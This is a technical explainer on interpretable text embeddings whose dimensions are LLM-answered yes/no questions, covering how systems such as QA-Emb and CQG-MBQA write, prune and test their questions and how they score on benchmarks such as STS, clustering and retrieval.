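# Text embeddings built from yes/no questions: choosing the questions and matching dense embeddings

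## What a question embedding is and how it is compared with a dense one

A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that a computer can compare two texts by comparing their lists. The list is called a vector, and each position in it is a dimension. Search engines use embeddings to find documents that match a query, and analysts use them to sort large collections by topic. Some neuroscientists use them to predict how a listener's brain responds to a story.

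Most embeddings are dense. A neural network called the encoder turns the text into hundreds or thousands of decimal numbers, none of which has a stated meaning. In a question embedding, each number is the answer to one fixed yes/no question about the text: 1 for yes, 0 for no. *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version called QA-Emb, in which a large language model answers the questions. Question embeddings are appealing because, when two texts come out as similar, a person can look up which questions got a yes for both. But a list of yes/no answers may not hold as much information about a text as a dense vector does.

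### Why nobody can read a dense embedding

A typical encoder computes a vector for every word in its context and averages these into one vector for the whole text. Its developers then train it on pairs. Some pairs belong together, such as a question and its answer, and others do not. Training adjusts the network until the vectors of matching texts lie close together and the rest lie far apart. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

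cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

This procedure does not give any single number a fixed meaning. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Rotating both by ninety degrees gives (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), which changes every number but leaves the similarity at 0.6. Likewise, in a thousand dimensions, rotating the vectors of all texts together leaves every similarity unchanged. Training based only on similarities therefore does not require the 412th number, say, to represent "mentions money", though some dimension may happen to line up with a recognisable topic.

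Wang, Shen and Huang (2025), in *LDIR*, report that a dense embedding usually has 768 to 4,096 numbers. When a search engine returns an odd document, its operator can see that the similarity was high but cannot tell why from these numbers. Benara and colleagues argue that this lack of interpretability is most harmful in fields such as neuroscience and social science, where the goal is interpretation, and that it has held back the use of embeddings in medicine. Ye, O'Neill and colleagues, in *Steering semantic search with interpretable features from sparse autoencoders*, add that people who cannot interpret an embedding also have trouble steering a search that uses it.

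### Definition and similarity

Fix a list of m questions, the same for every text. Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, write the embedding of a text x as

e(x) = [a₁(x), a₂(x), …, aₘ(x)]

where aᵢ(x) is the answer to the i-th question. In their system a small model estimates the probability fᵢ(x) that the answer is yes, and aᵢ(x) is 1 if that probability exceeds a threshold τ and 0 otherwise. Their illustration is a sentence reporting a study that found exercise good for health. With three questions (is it about health, is it about politics, does it describe research), its embedding is [1, 0, 1].

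The i-th number records whether a model answered yes to question i. The model can make mistakes, so the number may be wrong even though the question makes clear what it means.

Cosine similarity becomes very simple for vectors of this kind. The product of two matching numbers is 1 only if both are 1, so u · v counts the questions with a yes for both texts. The length of a vector is the square root of its number of yeses. Hence

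similarity of x and y = shared yeses / √(yeses of x × yeses of y)

For an example small enough to check by hand, take three texts:

- Text A: "A nurse measured the patient's blood pressure on Monday."
- Text B: "The doctor checked my heart rate this morning."
- Text C: "The mayor opened a new bridge on Monday."

| Question | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the text about health? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
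| 2. Does the text state when something happened? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Does the text mention a measurement? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. Does the writer refer to himself or herself? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5. Does the text mention a built structure? | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6. Does the text mention a person's job? | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The embeddings are the columns: A is [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1], B is [1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1] and C is [0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1], with four, five and three yeses. A and B share four yeses, so their similarity is 4/√20, or 0.89. A and C share two, which gives 2/√12, or 0.58. B and C also share two, and 2/√15 is 0.52.

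The two medical texts have the highest score because they share four yes answers: both are about health, state a time, mention a measurement and mention a job. The time and the job are poor reasons to match them, since the text about the mayor also includes both. Without questions 2 and 6, the similarity of A and B falls only to 0.82, while the similarity of A and C drops from 0.58 to zero. A question whose answer is yes for nearly every text raises all the scores without showing which texts belong together.

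The formula also gives no credit when two texts share a no. Neither A nor B mentions a built structure, but this adds nothing to their similarity. If question 5 is reversed to read "Is the text free of built structures?", its answers carry the same information, yet the similarity of A and B rises to 0.91 and that of A and C to 0.63. The similarity therefore depends on how the questions are worded, and especially on how rarely their answers are yes.

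The embedding also misses any difference that no question covers. If text B said that the doctor did *not* check the writer's heart rate, all six answers would stay the same, so the two versions would have a similarity of 1 even though they contradict each other. A seventh question could distinguish them, but many other cases would need their own questions, which is one reason working systems have thousands of questions.

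*A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which presents a system called CQG-MBQA, compares two real research titles in the same way, one on cocoa and one on dark chocolate. Both get a yes for using data from human participants and for relating to personal health. Only the cocoa study, which dealt with cognition in elderly people, gets a yes for research on neurological conditions. A reader can see from these answers what the two studies have in common and how they differ. Both also get a yes for being "intended for educational purposes", but this is true of so much writing that it explains very little.

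### Three standard tests

A readable embedding is of little use if it doesn't help compare texts, so researchers run question embeddings and dense ones through the same tests. Most of these tests come from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, a public collection that Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues (2022) presented in *MTEB*. It began with 58 datasets and eight types of task, and *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (2026) runs seven of the eight. Three types recur in the work on question embeddings, and papers usually multiply the scores by 100.

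**Semantic textual similarity (STS)** tests how well similarity scores match human judgment. People rate pairs of sentences from 0, for no overlap in meaning, to 5, for the same meaning. *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) reproduces examples in which two descriptions of a bird washing in a sink get a 5. Sentences about a woman playing the violin and a young lady listening to a guitar get a 1 because they share only a topic. Raters judge similarity of meaning, which is narrower than relatedness. For example, "night" and "day" are closely related but not very similar.

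The score is the Spearman correlation between the human ratings and the cosine similarities, and it depends only on the order of the pairs. Suppose people rate four pairs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and an embedding gives them similarities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. The embedding swaps the two middle pairs, so the differences in rank are 0, 1, 1 and 0. Their squares add up to 2, and the Spearman correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8. If the similarities were 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, the correlation would be 1. An embedding that gives every pair a high similarity can still do well on STS, as long as it ranks them in the right order.

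**Clustering** starts from texts with known labels, such as posts from different newsgroups. A standard algorithm, k-means, sorts the embeddings into as many groups as there are labels, without seeing the labels. The score is the V-measure, from Rosenberg and Hirschberg's *V-Measure* (2007). It is the harmonic mean, 2hc/(h + c), of homogeneity (h), which is high when each group contains texts with only one label, and completeness (c), which is high when all texts with the same label are in one group. A high value on one can't make up for a very low value on the other. For example, putting every text into a single group gives perfect completeness but zero homogeneity, so the V-measure is zero.

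V-measure penalizes mistakes heavily. Suppose an algorithm clusters three posts about hockey and three about space, and its only mistake is to put one space post with the hockey posts. Homogeneity is then 0.46, completeness is 0.50, and the V-measure is 0.48. Misplacing one post in six lowers the score by more than half, which helps put published scores in the thirties and forties (out of 100) in context.

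**Retrieval** imitates a search engine. The test supplies queries, a collection of documents and a record of which documents are relevant to each query, and the embedding ranks the documents by their similarity to the query. nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain) scores the top ten results. A relevant document at rank r adds 1/log₂(r + 1) points, which is 1 at rank 1, 0.63 at rank 2 and 0.43 at rank 4. The score is the total divided by the best possible total. If a query has two relevant documents and they appear at ranks 1 and 4, nDCG@10 is 1.43/1.63, or 0.88.

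A good result on one test is weak evidence about the others. In the tables of Muennighoff and colleagues, two dense encoders, the supervised version of SimCSE and MPNet, have similar STS averages of 79.1 and 80.3. On retrieval, SimCSE averages 21.8 and MPNet 43.8. Comparing a question embedding with SimCSE on STS alone could therefore make it seem better suited to a search engine than it is. None of the three scores measures whether a person can understand the vector.

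### Other representations that people can read

Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, survey the field and sort its methods by where the explanation comes from. Attribution methods leave a dense embedding unchanged and then identify which words in two texts produced their similarity. Set-based methods represent a text as a collection of smaller vectors, for instance one per word, and show which parts of one text match which parts of the other. Space-shaping methods build the vector so that its dimensions have a meaning from the start. Question embeddings belong to this last group, along with several older and newer methods.

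The oldest is the bag of words, in which each dimension belongs to one word of the vocabulary and records how often that word occurs. Anyone can read it, but it treats synonyms as unrelated words. If each dimension records only whether its word is present, texts A and C above, which share "a", "the", "on" and "Monday", get a cosine similarity of 0.47, while the two medical texts, which share only "the", get 0.12. A reader would say the medical texts are the more similar pair. Even so, when Cer and colleagues used this method as the baseline in their 2017 competition, it would have placed 23rd among 44 systems. A question embedding uses the same arithmetic but replaces "does this word occur?" with questions about content.

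BM25 is a refined form of word matching that many search engines use. It scores a document against a query by adding a contribution for each query word that the document contains. Rare words count for more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the last, and a correction keeps long documents from scoring high just because they are long. Since the score is a sum over words, a person can see which words produced it. BM25 is competitive in retrieval, where a query and a relevant document often share distinctive words.

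A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named in advance, then makes its decision from those predictions alone. To identify the species of a bird in a photograph, for example, it might first predict wing colour and beak shape. A question embedding resembles the first step on its own. A concept bottleneck serves one known decision, so its designers can ask which concepts help with it, but a general-purpose embedding has to serve searches and groupings that nobody has thought of yet.

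Wang and colleagues use sample texts, called anchor texts, instead of questions. Each number in the embedding measures how similar the new text is to one anchor text. A few hundred of these decimals replace thousands of yes/no answers, but "0.83 similar to this paragraph" is vaguer than an answer to a question.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a dense vector from a much longer list of features, only a few of which may be active for any one text. A person or a language model then inspects the texts that activate a feature and gives it a label such as "dog" or "positive tone". *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* uses the features as an embedding and reports better results than dense embeddings for finding documents with a stated property. The label may fit badly because someone guesses it after the network has learned the feature. In a question embedding,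 the question fixes the feature's meaning in advance, although the answer may be wrong.

The builder of a question embedding has four jobs. The first is to choose the questions. Choosing the six above took a minute only because there were three texts to tell apart. The second is to get every question answered for every text, which means ten billion answers for a million texts and ten thousand questions. The third is to make sure the answers separate texts that are alike from texts that merely share a setting or a day of the week. The fourth is to check that the answers are correct and that a person can still learn something from a comparison when several hundred questions have the answer yes for both texts.

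## Writing the questions by hand or by prompting a language model

The simplest way to get good questions is to ask someone who reads such texts for a living. In *CHiLL*, McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues (2023) asked a radiologist, who was also a co-author, to list the yes/no questions a specialist would ask when assigning written chest X-ray reports to twelve categories, including pneumonia, fracture and edema. The 105 questions ranged from ones anyone can follow, such as "Does this patient have an enlarged heart?", to ones that take some training, such as "Does this patient have a bat wing opacity?"

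Flan-T5, a language model small enough to run on one graphics card inside a hospital, answered every question for every report. The main version of the system recorded each answer as the probability the model gave to "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", rather than as a 1 or 0. A logistic regression then learned one weight per question for each category, so a doctor could see which answers had raised a report's score for "pneumonia".

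McInerney and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen report from a category gets a higher score than a randomly chosen report from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. The 105 probabilities gave an average AUROC of 0.889 and plain yes/no answers 0.828, while asking Flan-T5 for the category directly gave 0.800. Weighted counts of 100 words did about as well as the probabilities, at 0.881. Counts of 30,000 words reached 0.952, and a fine-tuned neural network reached 0.991. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the questions, because an automatic labeller had derived the categories from the wording of the reports, and the category's name often appears in the text.

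In a second experiment, on general hospital notes, the researchers began with ten questions about common diagnoses and added two of their own, on whether the patient had a chronic illness and whether the condition was life-threatening. Adding these raised the AUROC for predicting death in hospital from 0.752 to 0.806. The AUROC for predicting readmission within 30 days rose only from 0.614 to 0.626, which is within the margin of error.

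Even an expert's list can miss useful features. While marking up 50 reports to check Flan-T5's answers, the radiologist noticed many that the 105 questions did not cover. Experts can also write questions that merely restate the prediction. "Is the patient at risk of death?" would help predict death in hospital, but a doctor would still want to know what in the notes led to the yes. McInerney and colleagues warn against such questions and dropped two categories that matched a question exactly, but their list still includes "Is this patient normal?" for the category "no finding".

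Patel, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Style Embeddings via Prompting LLMs*, built LISA, an embedding of writing style with 768 dimensions. Each dimension is a statement such as "The author is using an emoji", which serves as a yes/no question, and its value is the estimated probability that the statement is true. The researchers took the first 87 statements from surveys of stylometry, the measurement of writing style. To find the other 681, they had GPT-3 describe the style of 10,000 Reddit posts by 1,000 authors and break its descriptions into short sentences, which produced about 1.3 million statements. They kept only statements that turned up for at least 10 authors and for no more than 600, and skipped any that closely resembled one already chosen. The upper limit removes statements that are true of nearly everybody.

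LISA matched texts by style with an accuracy of 0.71, or up to 0.79 after the researchers fitted weights to texts by known authors, compared with 0.74 for a dense style embedding. In a harder version of the test, one of the wrong choices has the same content as the target text. Guessing would give 0.50 there, but the dense embedding scored 0.25 and no version of LISA got above 0.05, so the scores for statements chosen to describe style still depended on content. Patel and colleagues also inspected 2,000 high-scoring statements by hand. About 10% were plainly wrong, and another 6% reflected a spurious correlation. For example, one excited post with no exclamation marks scored 1.00 for "The author uses two exclamation marks."

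Flan-T5 and GPT-3 are long out of date, and these error rates don't apply to current models. In newer research on style, *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts* (2026) replaces the fixed list with a decoder trained to turn a dense style vector into a written instruction that would make a language model write in that style. But gaps in the list and questions that restate the answer have little to do with the model's age, and both problems recur when a language model writes the questions.

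### How QA-Emb gets its questions from GPT-4

QA-Emb puts GPT-4 in the expert's place. Its main task was to predict the brain responses of people listening to stories, using answers about the ten words they had just heard. Benara and colleagues define the best set of questions, Q*, as the one whose answers give the most accurate predictions:

Q* = argmin over Q of { min over θ of [ Σᵢ ‖Y⁽ⁱ⁾ − θᵀ v_Q(X⁽ⁱ⁾)‖ + λ‖θ‖ ] }

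Here X⁽ⁱ⁾ is the i-th text, v_Q(X⁽ⁱ⁾) is the list of its 0/1 answers to the questions in Q, Y⁽ⁱ⁾ is the measured response, and θ holds the weights that turn answers into a prediction. The inner part is ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty of strength λ on large weights. (Ridge regression normally squares both norms, but the paper's formula leaves the squares out.)

For any given list of questions, a computer can solve the inner part quickly. The outer part is hard because Q ranges over every possible set of yes/no questions in English. Training a neural network adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Questions can't be adjusted this way, because changing one word may leave the meaning alone or reverse it. There is also no formal rule for what counts as a valid yes/no question. Testing whether a new question helps requires a language model to answer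 it for every text in the training data.

So Benara and colleagues didn't try to solve the outer problem. They asked GPT-4 for questions that seemed likely to help, using six prompts:

1. 500 varied questions for classifying any input by its meaning.
2. 100 questions for classifying sentences from a first-person story.
3. 200 more questions of the same kind.
4. 100 questions about properties of a sentence that, going by the neuroscience and psychology literature, might matter for brain activity.
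5. 100 questions based on sample sentences from the stories. This prompt also lists questions already asked and tells GPT-4 to cover what they miss.
6. Further varied questions that might apply to a single sentence in a first-person story.

The first three prompts specify 800 questions in total, but the paper counts only 376 from them. The fourth and fifth bring the total to 518, and the sixth to 674. The average correlation between predicted and measured brain responses rose only from 0.111 with 376 questions to 0.115 with 518 and 0.116 with 674. The later questions probably cover mostly the same things as the earlier ones.

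None of these prompts gives GPT-4 information about where the regression is going wrong. Benara and colleagues describe a way to do that, which they leave to future work. One would find the texts with the largest prediction errors, have a language model summarise them, ask for new questions about what they have in common, and fit the regression again. This resembles gradient boosting, in which each new component of a model corrects the errors left by the previous ones.

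### Pruning the list

The next step is to discard most of the 674 questions. Elastic net can do this if there are measurements to predict. It is a linear regression with two penalties, one on the squares of the weights and one on their absolute values, and the second penalty drives many weights to exactly zero. The version in QA-Emb predicts 100 summary measures of brain activity at once and keeps or drops each question for all of them together. Benara and colleagues ran it at 20 penalty strengths and then fitted an ordinary ridge regression to the remaining questions. One setting left only 29 questions, and the model using them still outperformed an older readable model with 985 features.

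The 29 questions include both "Does the sentence mention a specific location or place?" and "Does the sentence reference a specific location or place?", with almost the same weight. Three others are about dialogue. The method for removing redundant questions kept these because its penalty on squared weights favours splitting a weight between two near-identical features over giving it all to one. A reader who takes the list as a description of the model would count the same property twice.

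The second way to prune, which needs no measurements, is to give a language model the whole list and a description of the task, and ask which questions are relevant. Benara and colleagues tested this on four collections of short texts with known classes: film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, AG News articles, texts labelled by emotion, and sentences from financial news. GPT-4 wrote 25 questions for each collection, and all 100 questions were answered for every text. GPT-4 then chose a subset of the questions for each collection, with 25.75 questions on average.

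| Collection | Score with all 100 questions | Score with GPT-4's selection |
|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 0.126 | 0.248 |
| AG News | 0.124 | 0.166 |
| Emotion | 0.046 | 0.057 |
| Financial phrasebank | 0.084 | 0.292 |
| Mean | 0.095 | 0.191 |

The score is the average distance between texts from different classes minus the average distance between texts from the same class. A score of zero would mean that texts from different classes are, on average, no further apart than texts from the same class. The mean score doubled, but the gain on the emotion texts was about the size of the standard errors.

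This is a much weaker test than the V-measure from the standard benchmarks. No algorithm has to find the groups. An average gap can also look healthy while many individual texts lie closer to the wrong class than to their own. And the size of the score depends on the length of the vector. Two 0/1 vectors that differ on d questions are √d apart, so asking every question twice would multiply all distances by √2 and raise the score by 41% without adding any information. (In this test the vectors got shorter, so length can't explain the gain.)

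GPT-4 had written 25 questions for each collection and selected about 26, so it may simply have picked out the film questions for the film reviews and the finance questions for the financial news. That would still be useful to anyone with a long mixed list, but it is much easier than telling which film questions separate good reviews from bad ones. The experiment has no comparison that would show which of the two GPT-4 did, such as a score for the original 25 questions alone.

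### Searching with feedback from labels

If the texts have labels, a program can test each new question by checking whether it improves predictions of those labels. The Text Bottleneck Model does this in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023). It converts answers such as "positive", "negative" and "uncertain" to +1, −1 and 0, and a linear model predicts the label from those numbers.

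The system starts with no questions and looks for training texts that have the same answers but that it gets wrong. Suppose it has questions about food and atmosphere only. A three-star review that praises both but complains of a short menu would get the same answers as a five-star review that praises everything. The system gives GPT-4 such cases, along with the existing questions, and GPT-4 generates a new question, in this example about the variety of the menu. A second prompt cleans up the wording. The system then refits the linear model and keeps the question if the score on 100 training texts improves by more than a set margin. It repeats these steps 30 times.

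On three sentiment datasets the average accuracy was 0.896, against 0.900 for a fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which offers no such explanation. On six other tasks it was 0.745 against 0.823, with large gaps for patents and fake news. Three of the authors judged the questions by hand. Only 1% were irrelevant, but 25% repeated another question and 15% gave away the label, the same fault that McInerney and colleagues warned of. These faults arise partly because the acceptance test scores the model on texts from its own training set, where an extra question rarely lowers the score, so a question can be accepted by luck.

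According to *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), the method is also expensive because it needs several GPT-4 queries per text, which restricted it to 250 texts per dataset.

Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, object to loops of this kind on two further grounds. The language model sees only a handful of misclassified texts at a time, and the loop can't revise a question once it has accepted it. Their own method, BC-LLM, keeps the number of questions fixed, usually at around five, and keeps replacing them. For a task such as predicting readmission from clinical notes, it works like this:

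1. **Start.** A language model extracts short key phrases from every note, such as "chronic kidney disease". A regression finds the phrases that best predict readmission, and the language model turns them into the first set of questions and answers these for every note.
2. **Drop a question.** The program removes one question and draws a random half of the notes. On that half, it fits a regression with the remaining questions and all the key phrases. The phrases with the largest weights point to whatever the remaining questions fail to explain.
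3. **Propose replacements.** The language model sees those phrases and suggests several new questions, each with a probability. From "chronic kidney disease" and "acute kidney injury" it might suggest "Does the patient have a history of kidney disease?" with a probability of 0.4.
4. **Answer them.** The language model answers all the candidates for each note in a single query.
5. **Accept or reject.** The program picks one candidate and compares the new set of questions with the old one on the half of the notes that played no part in the proposal.
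6. **Repeat.** It moves on to the next question, and goes through the whole set five times.

In the simplest version, with one candidate at a time, the probability of accepting it is

α = min(1, p(held-out labels | new set) / p(held-out labels | old set))

where both probabilities also take into account the labels in the first half. If the new set makes the held-out labels more likely, the program always accepts it. If it makes them a quarter as likely, the program accepts it one time in four. Accepting a worse set now and then keeps the search from getting stuck. It also means that the sets visited along the way form a sample of plausible answers, so a question that appears in 76% of them deserves more trust than one that appears in 6%. With several candidates, the choice and the acceptance rule also take into account the probabilities that the language model supplied.

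Splitting the data allows the language model to be shown one part while the rest is kept to check its proposals. A model shown no data proposes many irrelevant questions, and showing it all the data would leave none for checking. Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain regularity conditions and with enough data, the search settles on the most predictive sets of questions even if the model's initial guesses are poor.

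The tests of BC-LLM covered photographs as well as text. In 37 tasks, each requiring the method to tell apart the species within one bird family, its average accuracy was 0.680. A single round of suggestions based on predictive key phrases got 0.640, compared with 0.555 for a list of 370 features that a language model had suggested without seeing any data and 0.538 for a loop in the style of Ludan and colleagues. Most of the improvement over the 370-feature list therefore came from looking at the data once. Repeated search added less, and the confidence intervals for 0.640 and 0.680 overlap heavily.

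The results on clinical notes are similar. Feng and colleagues first simulated outcomes from five known questions, on matters like smoking and unemployment. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted these outcomes as well as a model that was given the true questions. On real readmissions of heart failure patients, adding four questions about the notes to a hospital's existing model raised the AUROC modestly, from 0.60 to 0.64 (interval 0.58 to 0.70). The benefit to readers was clearer. Four clinicians gave BC-LLM's questions an average of 2.5 out of 3 for relevance, and no other method scored above 2.1.

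More recent systems mostly try to reduce the computation or labelled data that the search needs. *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) also adds concepts one after another, but it uses a small language model and needs neither human labels for the concepts nor answers from a large model. *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification* (Zheng, Liu and Chen, 2026) is for tasks with only a few labelled examples. Its system refines the concepts as it goes and predicts from the similarity between a text and each concept. That avoids training a separate model to detect the concepts, but a degree of similarity is harder to interpret than a yes or a no.

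### Are prompted questions too generic?

A language model given little information about a collection tends to suggest questions that suit almost any text, and many of those get the same answer for almost every text in the collection. If the answer to a question is yes for 95% of texts, only 9.5% of randomly chosen pairs get different answers (2 × 0.95 × 0.05), compared with 50% for a question that splits the collection evenly.

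There is some evidence that this happens. Benara and colleagues attributed the low scores in their clustering test to questions that were "not particularly selective for each dataset". In the bird experiment, the 370 features suggested without data did much worse than questions based on what the photographs contained. Feng and colleagues found that with little training data, BC-LLM kept vague features such as a sharp beak, which every bunting has, and that it moved away from them as the data grew.

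A question can also sound specific and still fail. When Benara and colleagues checked how well language models answer yes/no questions, the models did worst on "Is the input about math research?" The texts that should have got a no came from other quantitative fields, such as chemistry, and were full of numbers and notation. The models said yes to most of them, so their accuracy was close to chance. This is partly an error in answering, but the question still does little to separate math research from other quantitative texts in the embedding.

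None of this directly measures how many of QA-Emb's 674 questions get a yes for nearly every text. A question that is useless for one collection may also be useful for another. "Does the sentence include dialogue?" is a very general question, yet it was among the most heavily weighted of QA-Emb's 29, because some ten-word fragments of a story contain dialogue and others don't. The radiologist's questions would get a no for almost every text outside a hospital, but that doesn't matter because they were meant only for hospital texts.

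Another argument for prompted questions is that a regression tolerates bad ones. A question answered yes for every text acts as a constant, and the regression already has a constant term, so the question wastes only the computation needed to answer it. Unweighted cosine similarity counts every question equally, so bad questions can distort it. The same list of questions can therefore work well for predicting brain responses and badly for comparing texts. For their retrieval test, Benara and colleagues learned a separate weight for each question.

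This is a good reply for anyone with a definite task and labelled data, but it doesn't show that a description of the task is enough to write the questions from. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) notes that useful concepts in text are often specific to a task, dependent on context and hard to list in advance. The radiologist knew the task well and still found that questions were missing when reading 50 reports. An expert or model writing the questions has to look at the texts, preferably ones that the current questions fail to separate. Someone building embeddings for a search engine or an unfamiliar archive has no labels to identify those texts, but can group similar texts and ask a language model what is true of one group and false of the others.

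## Deriving the questions from clusters of texts

CQG-MBQA does this with no labels and no description of a task. The first half of the name stands for contrastive question generation. Sun and colleagues show a language model a few similar texts together with texts from elsewhere in a large collection, and the model has to find questions whose answer is yes for the first group and no for the rest. (The second half, multi-task binary question answering, is the part of the system that answers the questions.)

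### From 6.8 million texts to 50,000 questions

The texts come from MEDI2, a varied public collection used to train encoders, which holds 6.8 million texts after exact duplicates are removed. A dense encoder called AnglE turns each text into a vector, and k-means groups the vectors into 5,000 clusters. The algorithm starts with one centre per cluster, assigns each text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its texts' vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters are stable. Each cluster contains 1,360 texts on average.

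For each cluster, a program then draws 42 texts at random:

- 6 **positives** from the cluster itself
- 18 **hard negatives** from the three nearest clusters, which resemble the positives but don't belong with them
- 18 **easy negatives** from all the other clusters, which usually have little in common with the positives

GPT-4o-mini receives all 42 texts, labeled as positive or negative, and generates ten questions that should get a yes for every positive text and a no for every negative one. Across 5,000 clusters, this produces 50,000 questions.

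Sun and colleagues explain hard negatives with an example that has four groups of animals: whales and dolphins, sharks and rays, giraffes and deer, and eagles and hawks. If the only negatives were eagles and hawks, either "Does it live in water?" or "Is it a mammal?" would be enough to pick out the whales and dolphins. Adding sharks and deer as negatives rules out both questions, because sharks live in water and deer are mammals. The model then has to find a more specific question, such as "Does the animal use echolocation to navigate and hunt?" The answer is also yes for bats, which are in none of the four groups, so the question can be useful for texts far from the cluster it came from.

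Broad questions do have some use. "Is it a mammal?" splits the eight animals evenly, so it distinguishes more pairs of animals than the echolocation question does. But cosine similarity counts only shared yeses. Whales and deer would score as more similar because both are mammals, while a shared yes on echolocation is much better evidence that two texts belong together.

A model can also satisfy the prompt by joining two broad questions, as in "Does it live in water and is it a mammal?" In early trials, the language model tended to do this instead of looking for a deeper difference, so the prompt tells it to avoid "and" and "or" unless they are necessary. This rule restricts only the wording. Another question in Sun and colleagues' illustration, "Is the animal a marine mammal?", combines the same two properties without using "and".

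### Scoring the questions and removing duplicates

GPT-4o-mini doesn't always follow the instructions, so each question has to pass a check on new texts, called probes. Five come from the question's own cluster, three from neighbouring clusters and two from the rest of the collection. GPT-4o-mini answers the question for all ten, and its quality is

quality = (yeses among positive probes) / 5 − (yeses among negative probes) / 5

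Suppose the answer to the echolocation question is yes for four of five texts about whales, because the fifth is about humpbacks, which don't echolocate. The answer is also yes for one of the five negatives, a text about bats. The question's quality is 4/5 − 1/5 = 0.6. A perfect question scores 1, and a question with the same answer for every text scores 0.

Ten probes make this a very coarse measure, with only eleven possible scores, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so ties are common among the ten questions from one cluster. The score also depends heavily on which texts the program draws. A question that is true of 80% of its cluster and 20% of the negatives would score 0.6 with unlimited probes. With ten probes, it gets a perfect 1 about one time in nine, and 0.2 or less about one time in eight.

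The formula also gives all negatives the same weight. A question that gets a yes for all five positives and all three hard negatives, but not for the easy ones, scores 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. It identifies the general subject but doesn't separate the cluster from its neighbours. A question that is too narrow, with a yes for only two positives and no negatives, also scores 0.4.

More probes would help. Sun and colleagues put the cost of generating all the questions at $2.52 and of probing at $1.92, so ten times as many probes should cost about $19.

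The program then keeps the best questions from each cluster, up to four. There is no minimum score, so a cluster with ten poor questions can still keep four of them. Finally, AnglE turns the questions into vectors, and if two have a cosine similarity above 0.8, the program drops the later one as a duplicate. This leaves 9,614 questions, fewer than two per cluster.

Oda and colleagues rebuilt the system in 2026 without the limit of four, because the limit might discard promising questions, and ended up with 16,419 questions. Their pseudocode removes duplicates within each cluster and then across clusters, each time dropping the question with the lower quality score. That is more sensible than dropping whichever comes later, but it has two odd consequences. If two near-duplicates have the same score, both are kept, which must happen often with only eleven possible scores. A question can also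 be dropped because it resembles a better one that is later dropped itself. Suppose A resembles B and B resembles C, but A and C are quite different, and their scores rise from A to C. A is dropped because of B, and B because of C, so no question like A remains on the list.

Their version has a higher STS average than the original, 79.3 against 77.6. They also trained the answering model differently, so the higher score doesn't show that the limit of four was a mistake.

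Sun and colleagues chose the number of clusters from a plot of the mean squared distance between texts and their cluster centres. The distance always falls as clusters are added, and they chose 5,000 because the curve seems to flatten around there. The bend can't be very sharp, since the distance stays between about 0.42 and 0.49 from 1,000 clusters to 9,000. For vectors of length 1, the average cosine similarity of two texts in the same cluster is roughly one minus this distance, so using nine times as many clusters raises the similarity from about 0.51 to 0.58 at most.

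The plot shows how tightly the clusters are packed, not how good the questions are. Oda and colleagues clustered the texts recursively to get questions at several levels of detail. The STS average was 78.8 with about 1,000 clusters and 79.3 with about 5,000.

Larger clusters need more sample texts. With 40 clusters, each contains about 170,000 texts, and a few positives may all come from one small part of the cluster. Oda and colleagues therefore used 12 positives and 72 negatives per cluster at that level, and went back to 6 and 36 for the smallest clusters.

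### Which parts of the method matter

Sun and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and measured the average score on seven STS datasets. The last row of the table shows their adaptation of QA-Emb for general use, which uses the same kind of answering model.

| Version | STS average |
|---|---|
| Full method | 77.60 |
| No negative texts in the prompt | 76.57 |
| No easy negatives | 76.26 |
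| No scoring with probes | 76.01 |
| No hard negatives | 75.26 |
| Adapted QA-Emb | 65.20 |

Every removal lowers the average score. In the table, removing hard negatives lowers it most, but the paper's text gives the figures for hard and easy negatives the other way round. The mistake is more likely in the text, because the table's averages match its scores for the individual datasets, but two row labels in the table may have been swapped. The differences are small either way, and there are no repeated runs to show how much the score varies by chance. On one of the seven datasets, the version without easy negatives beats the full method.

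In the second row, the prompt to GPT-4o-mini contained no negative texts, only an instruction that the answer should be no for "general articles". Surprisingly, this version still did better than the versions with only hard or only easy negatives, possibly because it kept all the negative probes. When Sun and colleagues removed the hard negatives, they did so in both the prompt and the probes, so the lower score may come from worse filtering rather than worse questions.

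The contrast with negative texts, which gives the method its name, therefore accounts for about one point of its 12.4-point difference from the adapted QA-Emb, and the probes account for 1.6. No version removes both the contrast and the probes, but most of the difference probably comes from something else, most likely the clusters. GPT-4o-mini is given six texts on much the same subject and has to identify what they share. In the adapted QA-Emb it was also given 42 texts at a time, but they came from all over the collection, and most of what can be said about 42 unrelated texts is generic.

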